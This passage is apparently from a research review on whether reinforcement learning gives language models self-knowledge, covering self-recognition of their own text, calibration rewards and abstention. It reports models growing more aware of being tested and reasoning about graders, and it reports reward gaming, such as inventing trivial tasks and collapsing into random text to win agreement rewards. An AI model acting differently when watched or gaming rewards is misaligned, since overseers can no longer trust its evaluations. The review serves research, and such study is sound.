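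This is weaker evidence against Yue and colleagues than it appears. A model that solves a problem in 3.9% of attempts has a pass@128 above 0.99, so by their measure the problem was already within the base model's range. The model that never gave the answer before training still never gave it afterward, although partial credit taught it some of the steps. Training and testing also used the same problem, so the model may have learned that solution without getting better at mathematics. Still, going from 3.9% to 92.2% is a large practical change, and it shows that a behavior can be within reach even when training with pass-or-fail grades fails to produce it.

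Partial credit worked here because the grader could recognize the steps of a correct solution. To build a self-model the same way, a grader would need measurements of this particular model's reliability at each step, taken over many attempts.

Marks and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has taught networks with random starting weights to play Go at a superhuman level without human examples. They cite mixed evidence on whether it can also build new abilities in language models. Models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining text, but small pretrained models appeared to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

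### Where the predictions differ

The closed-loop argument predicts that a model's information about itself comes from acting on its own outputs, and becomes more accurate about that particular network as on-policy training continues. On the selection view, the information comes from the pretraining documents, so changing what they say about AI systems should change how the finished model describes itself and behaves. Marks and colleagues cite a result that the closed-loop argument gives no reason to expect. Tice and colleagues (2026) added more descriptions of either harmful or good AI behavior to the pretraining data and found that the finished assistant behaved accordingly.

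If reinforcement learning only selects an existing self-model, two networks with similar assistant characters but different abilities should make similar claims about themselves, including the same mistakes. This fits Blandfort's finding that answers to questions about AI agents in general predicted a model's conduct about as well as answers to questions about the model itself. If the closed-loop argument is right, such mistakes should shrink where they reduce reward.

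The two views also differ on when the self-model forms. If reinforcement learning only selects, self-tracking features should already be present in the pretrained model, and supervised training on other people's text should be able to bring them out. G. and Lindsey report that lower entropy on a model's own text appears before any on-policy training, which fits this prediction. Their finding of essentially no such effect in the pretrained version of Olmo 3 is harder to reconcile with it. A supporter of the selection view can reply that the feature was present but unused, but this is hard to refute unless researchers say in advance how they would detect an unused feature.

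The two views should differ more in what they predict for heavily trained models. The forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that selection may describe light reinforcement learning but not training under strong pressure, which makes a model's written reasoning less readable and less faithful. No human-like character would reason that way. Marks and colleagues also expect that, as developers scale up later training, the argument that it mostly draws out existing abilities will weaken, although they saw no decline in the persona account's usefulness during 2025. A self-model built by reinforcement learning should therefore be easiest to find in the most heavily trained models, as a feature with no counterpart in the pretrained version. Researchers could still easily miss it, because Marks and colleagues warn that features learned from scratch may be harder to interpret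 than those carried over from pretraining.

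## Does self-recognition require training on one's own samples?

The closed-loop argument and the selection view differ on when a model should start to recognize its own text. G. and Lindsey measured how confident models are when they read their own writing and when they read another model's, and repeated this at each stage of one model's training.

### Confidence as a sign of recognition

When a model reads a finished text, it still computes probabilities for the next token at every position. G. and Lindsey take the entropy of each prediction:

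H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of one possible next token, and the sum runs over all of them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Entropy is 0 when one token has a probability of 1, and 0.69 nats when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers, compared with 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, which is about the entropy of a choice among six equally likely tokens.

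Chat answers and web pages differ in more than their authors, so the next experiment held the topic fixed. Llama and four other chat models answered the same 20 questions, such as what causes earthquakes. Llama then read every answer as the Assistant's turn in a conversation, as the user's turn, and as plain text. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was largest in the Assistant's turn.

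When all five models read every model's answers, each was most confident on its own answers. If Llama's answers had just been easy for anyone to predict, all five models would have been most confident on them.

The pretrained version of Llama was about equally uncertain when reading the same answers, regardless of who had written them. So sharing the finished model's pretraining isn't enough to make its answers especially predictable. But the pretrained version had not written any of these answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether a pretrained model recognizes its own samples.

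G. and Lindsey also told all five models to write as the same persona, either a pirate or a scientist, and each model was still most confident on its own text. In another test, Llama wrote under eight personas and read each text under all eight. Its entropy was lowest when the reading persona matched the writing persona, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant. The persona therefore matters, but it doesn't account for the whole effect, and each model may have its own way of writing as a given persona.

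The effect depends strongly on model size. Models with about 2 billion parameters were as uncertain about their own text as about other models', or slightly more so. The gap grew with each larger size class and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion parameters. Each class contained only two or three models from different families, so other factors varied along with size. Larger models are also better at telling writers apart in general, which could explain the growing gap as well as self-modeling does.

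### The stages of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is useful here because its developers released a version from each stage of training. G. and Lindsey had each of four versions of the 32-billion-parameter model read its own answers and those of the five chat models.

| Version | Assistant's turn | User's turn and plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No difference | No difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | More confident on its own text | Less confident on its own text |
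| After direct preference optimization (DPO) | More confident on its own text | More confident on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Gap slightly wider | Gap wider, with the larger increase here |

G. and Lindsey conclude that SFT creates a form of self-recognition that depends on the marker for the Assistant's turn, that DPO removes that dependence, and that RLVR sharpens the recognition. They call the success of SFT and DPO surprising, because neither requires the model to train on its own samples.

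This reasoning depends on where the SFT and DPO data came from. According to *Olmo 3*, the Think version, which reasons before answering, was trained on about 2.25 million example answers. QwQ-32B wrote most of the answers for mathematics, code and precise instruction following, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for chat and safety. The developers removed answers in which another model identified itself, and included 290 prompts about Olmo's identity. All 200,000 DPO preference pairs came from two Qwen models.

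G. and Lindsey don't specify whether they tested the Think version or the Instruct version, which answers directly. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and then trained on answers from sources such as GPT-4.1. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the Instruct version's preference pairs came from a pool of 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. If that pool included earlier Olmo models, a small part of the data may have resembled Olmo 3's own writing. But nearly all of the training text before RLVR came from other developers' models, so "off-policy" fairly describes both versions.

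One exception occurred before fine-tuning, in the last stage of pretraining, which taught the model to handle long documents. The developers inserted tasks written by OLMo 2 Instruct 32B into some of the documents. These documents made up about 16% of that stage's tokens, although OLMo 2 wrote only part of each. Pretraining also included some reasoning traces and instruction data from other models, without chat markers. The pretrained Olmo 3 still showed no difference between its own text and others'. Pretraining on text by AI assistants, including a closely related model, was therefore not enough to create the effect.

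The markers help explain why recognition after SFT was limited to the Assistant's turn. The developers kept them out of pretraining because models pretrained with them wrote them into their answers, which ruined test scores. The model therefore first saw an Assistant marker, and learned what usually follows it, during SFT.

In the experiment on the training stages, no other model read Olmo's answers, a control that the five-model comparison included. If RLVR made Olmo's writing more formulaic, any model would find it easier to predict, and the gap would widen without better self-recognition. This objection applies less to the SFT result, because text that is easier for every model to predict should lower the entropy in all three formats, but after SFT the model was less confident on its own text outside the Assistant's turn.

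### How surprise can produce the effect

G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to how surprising each token is. The surprise S of a token is −log of the probability that the model had given it. They took a fixed text, added one of several possible next tokens, and measured how much the entropy of the following prediction changed. The results fit roughly a straight line:

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

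H is the entropy before the token arrives, and ΔH is the change in entropy afterwards. The slope a measures the model's sensitivity to a token that is more surprising than expected, and it was similar in the finished and pretrained models.

Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so H is 0.80 nats. If the model samples from these probabilities, the average surprise is also 0.80, so the first term of the formula is zero on average. If another author uses the three tokens 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, the average surprise is 1.71, and the model becomes less confident about what follows. A model's own text therefore keeps it confident, even if nothing in the network represents that the model wrote the text.

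The same calculation shows that this mechanism is not specific to the model's own text. An author who always writes the first token has an average surprise of only 0.36, so the model would become more confident on that author's text than on its own samples.

The effect of post-training shows up in the intercept β, which was near zero for the pretrained model and for the finished model on web text, but strongly negative for the finished model in a chat. In a chat, the finished model's confidence rose after a token even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected. G. and Lindsey measured this only at the start of an answer, where confidence might rise simply because the first word settles much of what comes next.

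Shifting the model's activations along the pattern for surprise also changes its entropy, which supports their suggestion that SFT could produce recognition through a cascade. Training on the Assistant's turns makes the model more confident in those turns, so the tokens it samples are less surprising, and its existing response to low surprise makes it more confident still. Another model's answer interrupts this cascade with tokens the model would not have chosen. None of these steps requires training on the model's own samples.

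G. and Lindsey leave open whether on-policy reinforcement learning produces a different kind of recognition from the one they measured. They suggest that selecting the data by outcome or preference, and training only on the Assistant's turns, may matter more than whose samples the model trains on.

Surprise may not be the whole explanation. G. and Lindsey kept the same model and chat format but replaced the model's answers with ones from a small Qwen model. The activation patterns for entropy and surprise on Qwen's answers pointed in directions nearly unrelated to those on the model's own answers, even at matching levels of entropy and surprise. So the model processes its own answers differently from Qwen's in some way that the amount of surprise doesn't capture. That difference could still be about style, since text from any two writers may produce different activations.

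### Choosing a topic, and noticing a planted opening

G. and Lindsey also found that the finished model settles on a topic before it writes its first token. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. For every request, the finished model's answers were concentrated on fewer topics than the pretrained model's.

To interfere with this choice, they started an answer with a topic they had picked themselves, for example "Haggis is". The model would have written this opening itself if asked to describe haggis, but after the open request about food, the opening probably conflicts with the model's choice. The finished model's entropy over the next 300 tokens was higher after the open request in all eight cases. The pretrained model showed the reverse, presumably because the opening narrowed a choice it had not yet made. One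 sentence in the paper reverses the finished model's result, but the section's heading, the figure and the abstract support the version given here.

This comes closer to a self-model than the surprise effect does, because the network holds information about what it will do. But the experiment compares only a pretrained and a finished model, so it doesn't show which stage of training created the early choice. Imitating assistants that favor a few popular topics might be enough to produce it.

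In the last experiment, the model read that there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer. It then answered the question and said whether someone else had written the opening. When researchers had supplied the opening, the model's probability of saying so was between 0.56 and 0.99 in the five domains where short openings reliably triggered detection. G. and Lindsey left out the other three domains here.

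As a model reads, it stores information about each token that it uses when processing later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced what the model had stored for the open request with what it would store for the matching specific request, such as "Describe haggis". The planted opening then fitted the request, and the probability of detection fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. Conversely, when the model had chosen its own topic, replacing the stored request with one about a different topic could make it report a planted opening in all eight domains.

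The reverse test is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone can see that an answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis. Detecting "Haggis is" after an open request about food is more informative, because haggis is a good answer to that request. To flag it, the model has to use information about what it would have chosen or how it usually begins an answer.

The changes worked even when G. and Lindsey made them only after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict. Changing only the part of the stored information related to entropy and surprise had no effect, while changing the rest reproduced the full effect. So the verdict relies on a different mechanism from the rise and fall in confidence. In one transcript the model explained its verdict by saying the opening was more poetic than its usual tone. If the verdict usually comes from comparing the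 answer with the request, an explanation like this may be wrong even when the verdict is right.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. When researchers put the unrelated word "bread" into the model's answer, the model later called it an accident. But if they first added an activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the earlier text, the model accepted the word as intended. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The model's judgment about its own action therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text.

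A model can easily get questions of this kind right by habit. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to say yes when asked whether they detected a change. This problem affects G. and Lindsey's results less, because their model usually reported no planted opening when there was none.

### Self-recognition or familiar text?

Before these experiments, most research on self-recognition concerned models that grade other models' answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models prefer their own summaries, and that this preference grew in proportion to their ability to recognize those summaries. Supervised training on a small number of examples made a model much better at recognizing its own summaries. So explicit recognition doesn't need reinforcement learning either, at least when the training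 labels identify the model's own text.

Models may favor their own answers simply because they prefer text they find predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka and Takahashi, 2024) found that models gave predictable answers higher scores than human graders did, whether or not the model had written them. A model's own answers are usually predictable to it, so it would favor them without knowing whose they are.

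Predictability is only a partial explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of bias between languages, found only a modest correlation (about −0.3 to −0.4) between an answer's unpredictability and a model's preference for it. According to G. and Lindsey, Ackerman and Panickssery found that predictability was a poor guide to whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would claim a text as its own. They also found a pattern in the model's activations that could make it claim or disown a text. G. and Lindsey suggest that both accounts are partly right, since confidence and explicit verdicts came from different mechanisms in their own results.

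Explicit recognition is also unreliable. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and their answers were close to chance. It also asked each model whether it had written a text. With ten possible authors, always saying no would be right 90% of the time, and most models did worse. Those with high accuracy got it mainly by saying no, the opposite of the habit that *Sleight of Word Benchmark* warns about. By this measure, a model can be more confident on its own text and still be almost unable to say whether it wrote it.

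### Evaluation awareness during reinforcement learning

G. and Lindsey speculate that recognizing its own text may help a model recognize that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Researchers have also tracked evaluation awareness over the course of training, usually by measuring how often a model's written reasoning mentions a possible test.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI reported one of the largest increases. During part of o3's reinforcement learning, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), notes that this run aimed to improve capabilities, came before any safety training, and did not include alignment tests. The rate on capability tests stayed at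 zero. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the trend, because in one test the model thought about oversight more often while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

This is good evidence that on-policy reinforcement learning can increase a model's attention to its situation. It is weaker evidence of self-modeling, since the model mostly reasoned about graders and rewards. A model can learn that graders exist, and that guessing their criteria increases its reward, without knowing anything about its own habits. The run also had no comparison in which the same model learned from another model's attempts, so the increase could come from the score alone.

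Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, repeated this kind of measurement throughout the training of the Think version. They ran 444 harmful or adversarial prompts eight times each and used another model to detect mentions of a test. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the reasoning texts contained such a mention. The rate rose sharply with SFT and dropped with DPO. It rose again during RLVR, by a factor of about 1.5 on average over the five sets of prompts.

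The rise during SFT seems to come from the data. On 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data, DeepSeek R1's answers mentioned a possible test 21% of the time, against 8% for the preferred DPO answers and 1.6% for the rejected ones. R1 had gone through heavy reinforcement learning. So off-policy data can pass on habits that another model may have acquired on-policy, and a behavior that appears after SFT alone may still depend partly on reinforcement learning. The same might be true of recognition in G. and Lindsey's experiment.

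The fall during DPO is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because the preferred answers mentioned tests less often than the SFT answers had. A commenter objected that DPO trains on the difference between the two answers in a pair, and the preferred answers mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones, so the rate should have risen. DPO can lower the probability of both answers, which might partly explain the fall, but nobody has tested this.

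Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think allow a cleaner comparison for RLVR because they share all their data and differ only in the length of the RLVR stage, which lasted 750 steps for Olmo 3 and 2,300 for Olmo 3.1. A study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that mentions of a test roughly doubled from the first model to the second. The RLVR prompts covered mathematics, code, instructions and general chat, with no category for safety. As with o3, the model became more likely to mention tests on a kind of prompt that the training did not target.

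DPO made self-recognition more general in Olmo 3 but made mentions of a test much rarer. So the two don't always rise together, which is evidence against a simple version of G. and Lindsey's speculation. But what a model writes may be a poor guide to what it represents. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, even though the models never mentioned a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the difference between test and ordinary contexts becomes clearer in activations as models get larger. Self-recognition also increases with size, so both may partly reflect general ability.

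### What a clean test would vary

So far, no experiment varies only whose samples a model trains on. In Olmo 3, the step from DPO to RLVR changed the source of the samples, the kind of feedback, the prompts and the amount of training together. A clean test would train two copies of the same model with the same prompts and grading, one on its own attempts and the other on a different model's.

Training a model to imitate its own samples without any grades would not work as a comparison. The model already produces those samples at the rates imitation would teach, so the average update is zero. Subtracting a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged for the same reason. A model can therefore learn from its own text only if some attempts count more than others. Random grades are a better control, because clipping can make them narrow a model's choices even though they carry no information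 about success.

| Training text | Grades | If the pressure comes from acting on one's own outputs | If it comes from the score | If it comes from narrower choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own attempts | Correct | Recognition grows | Recognition grows | Recognition grows |
| Another model's attempts | Correct | Little change | Recognition grows | Recognition grows |
| Own attempts | Random | Little change | Little change | Recognition grows |
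| Another model's attempts | Random | Little change | Little change | Recognition grows |

The other model should solve each problem about as often as the model in training, since the information in a grade depends on the pass rate. Its writing should also be about as predictable to the model in training as that model's own, because a difference in predictability could itself affect the results. A natural choice is a sibling, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data in a different random order. If training on the sibling's attempts works as well as training on the model's own, the model is learning to recognize a family of similar models rather than itself in particular.

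Policy gradients can become unstable on another model's text, because pushing down tokens that are already unlikely can lower their probabilities without limit. DPO avoids much of this problem, so researchers could first compare preference pairs the model wrote with pairs the sibling wrote, using the same judge for both.

Every finished version should then read every other version's answers to new questions, to distinguish recognition from the effect of text that any reader finds easy. The Olmo developers have already trained their 7-billion-parameter model with RLVR directly after SFT, for 1,000 steps. Testing that version would show whether RLVR can make recognition work outside the Assistant's turn, as DPO did, but the effect may be too small to measure reliably in a model of that size.

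## Does reward training make models better judges of their own answers?

A model can recognize its own writing without knowing whether it is right. Schulman argues that reinforcement learning teaches a model the limits of its knowledge only if the score depends on how well the model judges itself, so the expected effect depends on the reward. If only correct answers are rewarded, a lucky guess scores the same as a sure answer, and the model's confidence should stay unreliable or get worse. Penalizing wrong answers should teach the model to abstain where it tends to fail. Scoring the model's stated confidence should make it more accurate. Rewarding the model for agreeing with itself should teach it nothing about its failures, because the score contains no outside information about them.

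Most of the experiments use two measures, expected calibration error and AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). To calculate expected calibration error, researchers group answers by the model's confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.6 has an error of zero, although it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Always stating 0.6 results in an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, while giving every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one results in 1. A model can therefore lower its calibration error by always stating a number closer to its average accuracy, but it needs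 information that differs from answer to answer to reach a high AUROC.

### Rewarding only correct answers

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the problem widely known by showing that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that later training removed much of that calibration. Three newer studies each measured a model before and after RLVR. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, once on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and once on mathematics. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen et al., 2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) both trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table gives results for the models' stated confidence before and after training.

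| Study | Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| | Six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, trained on mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| | Five other sets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
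| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| | Eight other sets | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |

Every time, calibration error fell on the training subject and rose on other subjects. The fall mostly reflects better answers, because a model that claims certainty about everything has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. After training on HotpotQA, the model got 37% of those questions wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37. On the six other sets, it got 46% wrong and had a calibration error of 0.46. Its stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

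The models had never practiced stating a confidence, so the numbers may understate how well they could have reported it. Ma and colleagues also measured confidence from the probability the model gave to the text it wrote. These probabilities ranked answers better than the stated numbers did, but their AUROC also fell during training, from 0.80 to 0.75. Overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for these probabilities and fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence, so whether training made the model more overconfident depends on which kind of confidence is measured. The overconfidence measure is also hard to interpret. By their definition it can't exceed the calibration error, yet they report an overconfidence of 0.362 and a calibration error of 0.248, so they probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone.

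Ma and colleagues explain the growing certainty by proving that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct attempt, unless the reward includes a term for variety. That certainty is justified on the training problem, but it can spread to similar problems where the same kind of attempt fails.

Rewarding only correctness also discourages abstention. When Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", the model soon almost never abstained. On four sets of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's share of right answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3%.

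Evidence on the largest commercial models is less direct. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical and graduate science questions, telling them that a wrong answer would lose 1 to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong, even when the penalty was high enough that a model should answer only if more than 99% certain. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 test, by contrast, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and others abstained more as the penalty rose. Those models were mostly newer, and the questions concerned obscure facts. A model may be better at detecting that it has never seen a fact than at detecting an error in its reasoning. Neither test compares a model with its version from before reinforcement learning, so neither shows what that training contributed.

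### Charging for wrong answers

When Wei and colleagues gave abstentions a score of 0 instead of −1, Llama's share of wrong answers fell to 20.5%, and its share of right answers was 31.0%. It avoided about 30 wrong answers for every right answer it lost. Qwen2.5-7B avoided only about 12 for every right answer it lost, and ended with 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with different penalties for wrong answers on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and wrong answers fell below 2%. With a penalty of 10, it refused 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80. By step 300 it refused only 10% of them, so it had not lost the ability to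 solve them, but it still refused more than 95% of the hard ones. However, difficulty depends on the puzzle's logical structure, so the model could have learned which kinds of puzzles to refuse without learning to judge its own answers.

Their experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics shows the selection more clearly. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model got 11.4% of problems wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, and abstained on about 6%. Wrong answers fell by about 5 points and right answers by about 1, so if the two models could solve the same problems, roughly five in six abstentions replaced an error. With a penalty of 10, the model got 2.75% wrong and abstained on 34%, so under the same assumption only about a quarter of its abstentions replaced errors. That is still better than abstaining at random, which would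 have replaced an error about one time in nine.

This kind of reward can also fail completely, as when the puzzle model refused everything at a penalty of 20. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to recognize the limits of their knowledge, describes the same collapse with rewards of +1, 0 and −1. Once every attempt in a group is "I don't know", the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from that group. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining moves models along a trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers. In Wei and colleagues' version of this test, a reward of 0.5 for abstaining gave 33.7% abstentions and 15.8% wrong answers, while a reward of −0.5 gave 15.4% abstentions and 26.9% wrong answers.

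Each penalty thus produces a model suited to one level of risk, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that adapting to another level generally requires retraining or a different model. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model for several levels by varying the penalty stated in the prompt. The model abstained more at higher penalties, but the effect was weak, and the model didn't match those trained for a single penalty. Training with a fixed penalty may therefore teach a model when to abstain without teaching it an estimate it can use for other decisions.

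### Scoring the confidence a model states

A more flexible approach is to have the model state a probability that its answer is right, and to score that number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

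The last term doesn't depend on q, so the score is lowest, which is best, when q = p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the usual reward of 1 for a right answer, and call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If a model has probability p of being right and states confidence q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². A model with a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 if it states 0.7 and 0.40 if it states 1. Since a model that states its true probability averages p², it also gains from giving the answer most likely to be right. Some proper scoring rules don't preserve this incentive to answer correctly. With the logarithmic score, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while one that deliberately gives a wrong answer with a stated confidence of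 zero gets 0.

On HotpotQA, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for training on correctness alone. Its AUROC was 0.69 against 0.50, and its accuracy was 62.1% against 63.0%. On mathematics, its calibration error was 0.10 against 0.26, its AUROC 0.67 against 0.47, and its accuracy 72.7% against 72.9%. The reward mattered more than the prompt. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without this analysis.

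Some of what the model learned may be information about the answer that any trained reader could find. Damani and colleagues also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read the solutions of the model trained only for correctness and predict whether each was right. Its AUROC was 0.66 on HotpotQA, slightly below RLCR's 0.69, and 0.78 on mathematics, well above RLCR's 0.67. Good confidence estimates on the training subject therefore don't require privileged access to the answering model's state, although the second copy did need a record of which of the first model's answers were right.

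Researchers disagree about whether RLCR lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest from 40.0% to 32.8% but raised it on MATH-500 from 88.0% to 90.2%. The AIME contest has only 30 problems, and Wang and colleagues, who trained the same model, found slightly higher accuracy with RLCR than with a reward for correctness alone. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss on AIME to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. If the model's more confident attempts are also more often right, training for accuracy raises its confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. They therefore reward the reasoning tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. Averaged over five mathematics tests, their method had 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.13.

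A separate obstacle is that the model rarely tries low numbers. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and mostly stated high values even when they were wrong. They prove that the update to each possible value is proportional to how often the model already states it:

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Here πᵢ is the probability of stating value i, ηᵢ is the number inside the network that sets this probability, uᵢ is the average reward for stating that value, and J is the average over all values. A value that the model states once in a thousand times gets a tiny update even if it would be much better. Goldberg raised the same problem about "I don't know." In one RLCR run, calibration error fell while AUROC did not rise, so the model mainly shifted its stated confidence among a few high values. Afterwards its accuracy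 was 39.1% lower on the difficult Minerva benchmark than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that right and wrong answers end up with the same stated confidence. The RLCR model still partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 across eight mathematics benchmarks, against 0.73 for a model rewarded only for correctness.

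### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Unlike the rewards discussed so far, the one in *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) doesn't require a known correct answer. The model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. Kale and Dhami then tested how often the model's judgment of a newly generated task matched the label it had intended. Over 30 rounds of training, this consistency rose from 33.56% to 42.99% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.22% to 48.29% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The 28% improvement reported in the abstract is Llama's relative gain, which equals about 9 percentage points. Most of that gain came in the first 15 rounds.

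These numbers don't show that the models know their abilities better. Coin-flip judgments would get an average reward of 0.64, and a model that called every task feasible would get the maximum of 1, regardless of its abilities. Kale and Dhami saw the models exploit this by inventing very simple or very complicated tasks, and added filters to remove them. They did not check whether the models could perform the tasks. F1, a combined measure of correct and missed detections, rose on an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, from 56.1% to 63.1% for Llama and from 62.2% to 68.3% for Qwen. But recognizing an unanswerable question depends partly on knowledge about questions rather than about one's own abilities, and the paper compared the trained models only with the untrained ones.

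In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained with a similar reward for longer and compared it with training on correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted each mathematics problem 32 times and got a reward for every attempt that matched its most common answer. At first this worked nearly as well as training on correct answers, because the most common answer is often right. Accuracy on new contest problems roughly doubled. On one training set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the model's reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

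This model would have scored higher than ever on a measure of confidence based on how often its answers agree with each other. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward is highest when the model gives the same response to everything, so this collapse is the optimal result of training on it. They suggest stopping training early and using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when, which reintroduces outside information about which answers are correct.

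### New subjects, and imitation with the same information

If training gives a model better access to its own uncertainty, the improvement should carry over to subjects it didn't train on, whereas it should not if the model has only learned which mathematics problems are hard. Wang and colleagues tested this, along with whether reinforcement learning is necessary. They sampled 50 attempts at each question from Qwen3-8B and set the confidence target for each attempt halfway between the question's success rate and the attempt's own score, which was 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to state these targets, with an equal number of examples for each value. They trained it to imitate the reasoning from correct attempts only.

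| Training | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Plain correctness | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

On mathematics, imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning once the examples included information about the model's own successes. On other subjects, imitation gave lower calibration error than reinforcement learning, but the model ranked its answers worse than it had before training. It had apparently become less confident in general, which suits harder questions but doesn't help it tell right answers from wrong ones. RLCR carried over better, but it raised AUROC by only about 4 points. Of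 the four other confidence rewards that Wang and colleagues tested, three raised AUROC by 1 to 4 points on new subjects and one lowered it.

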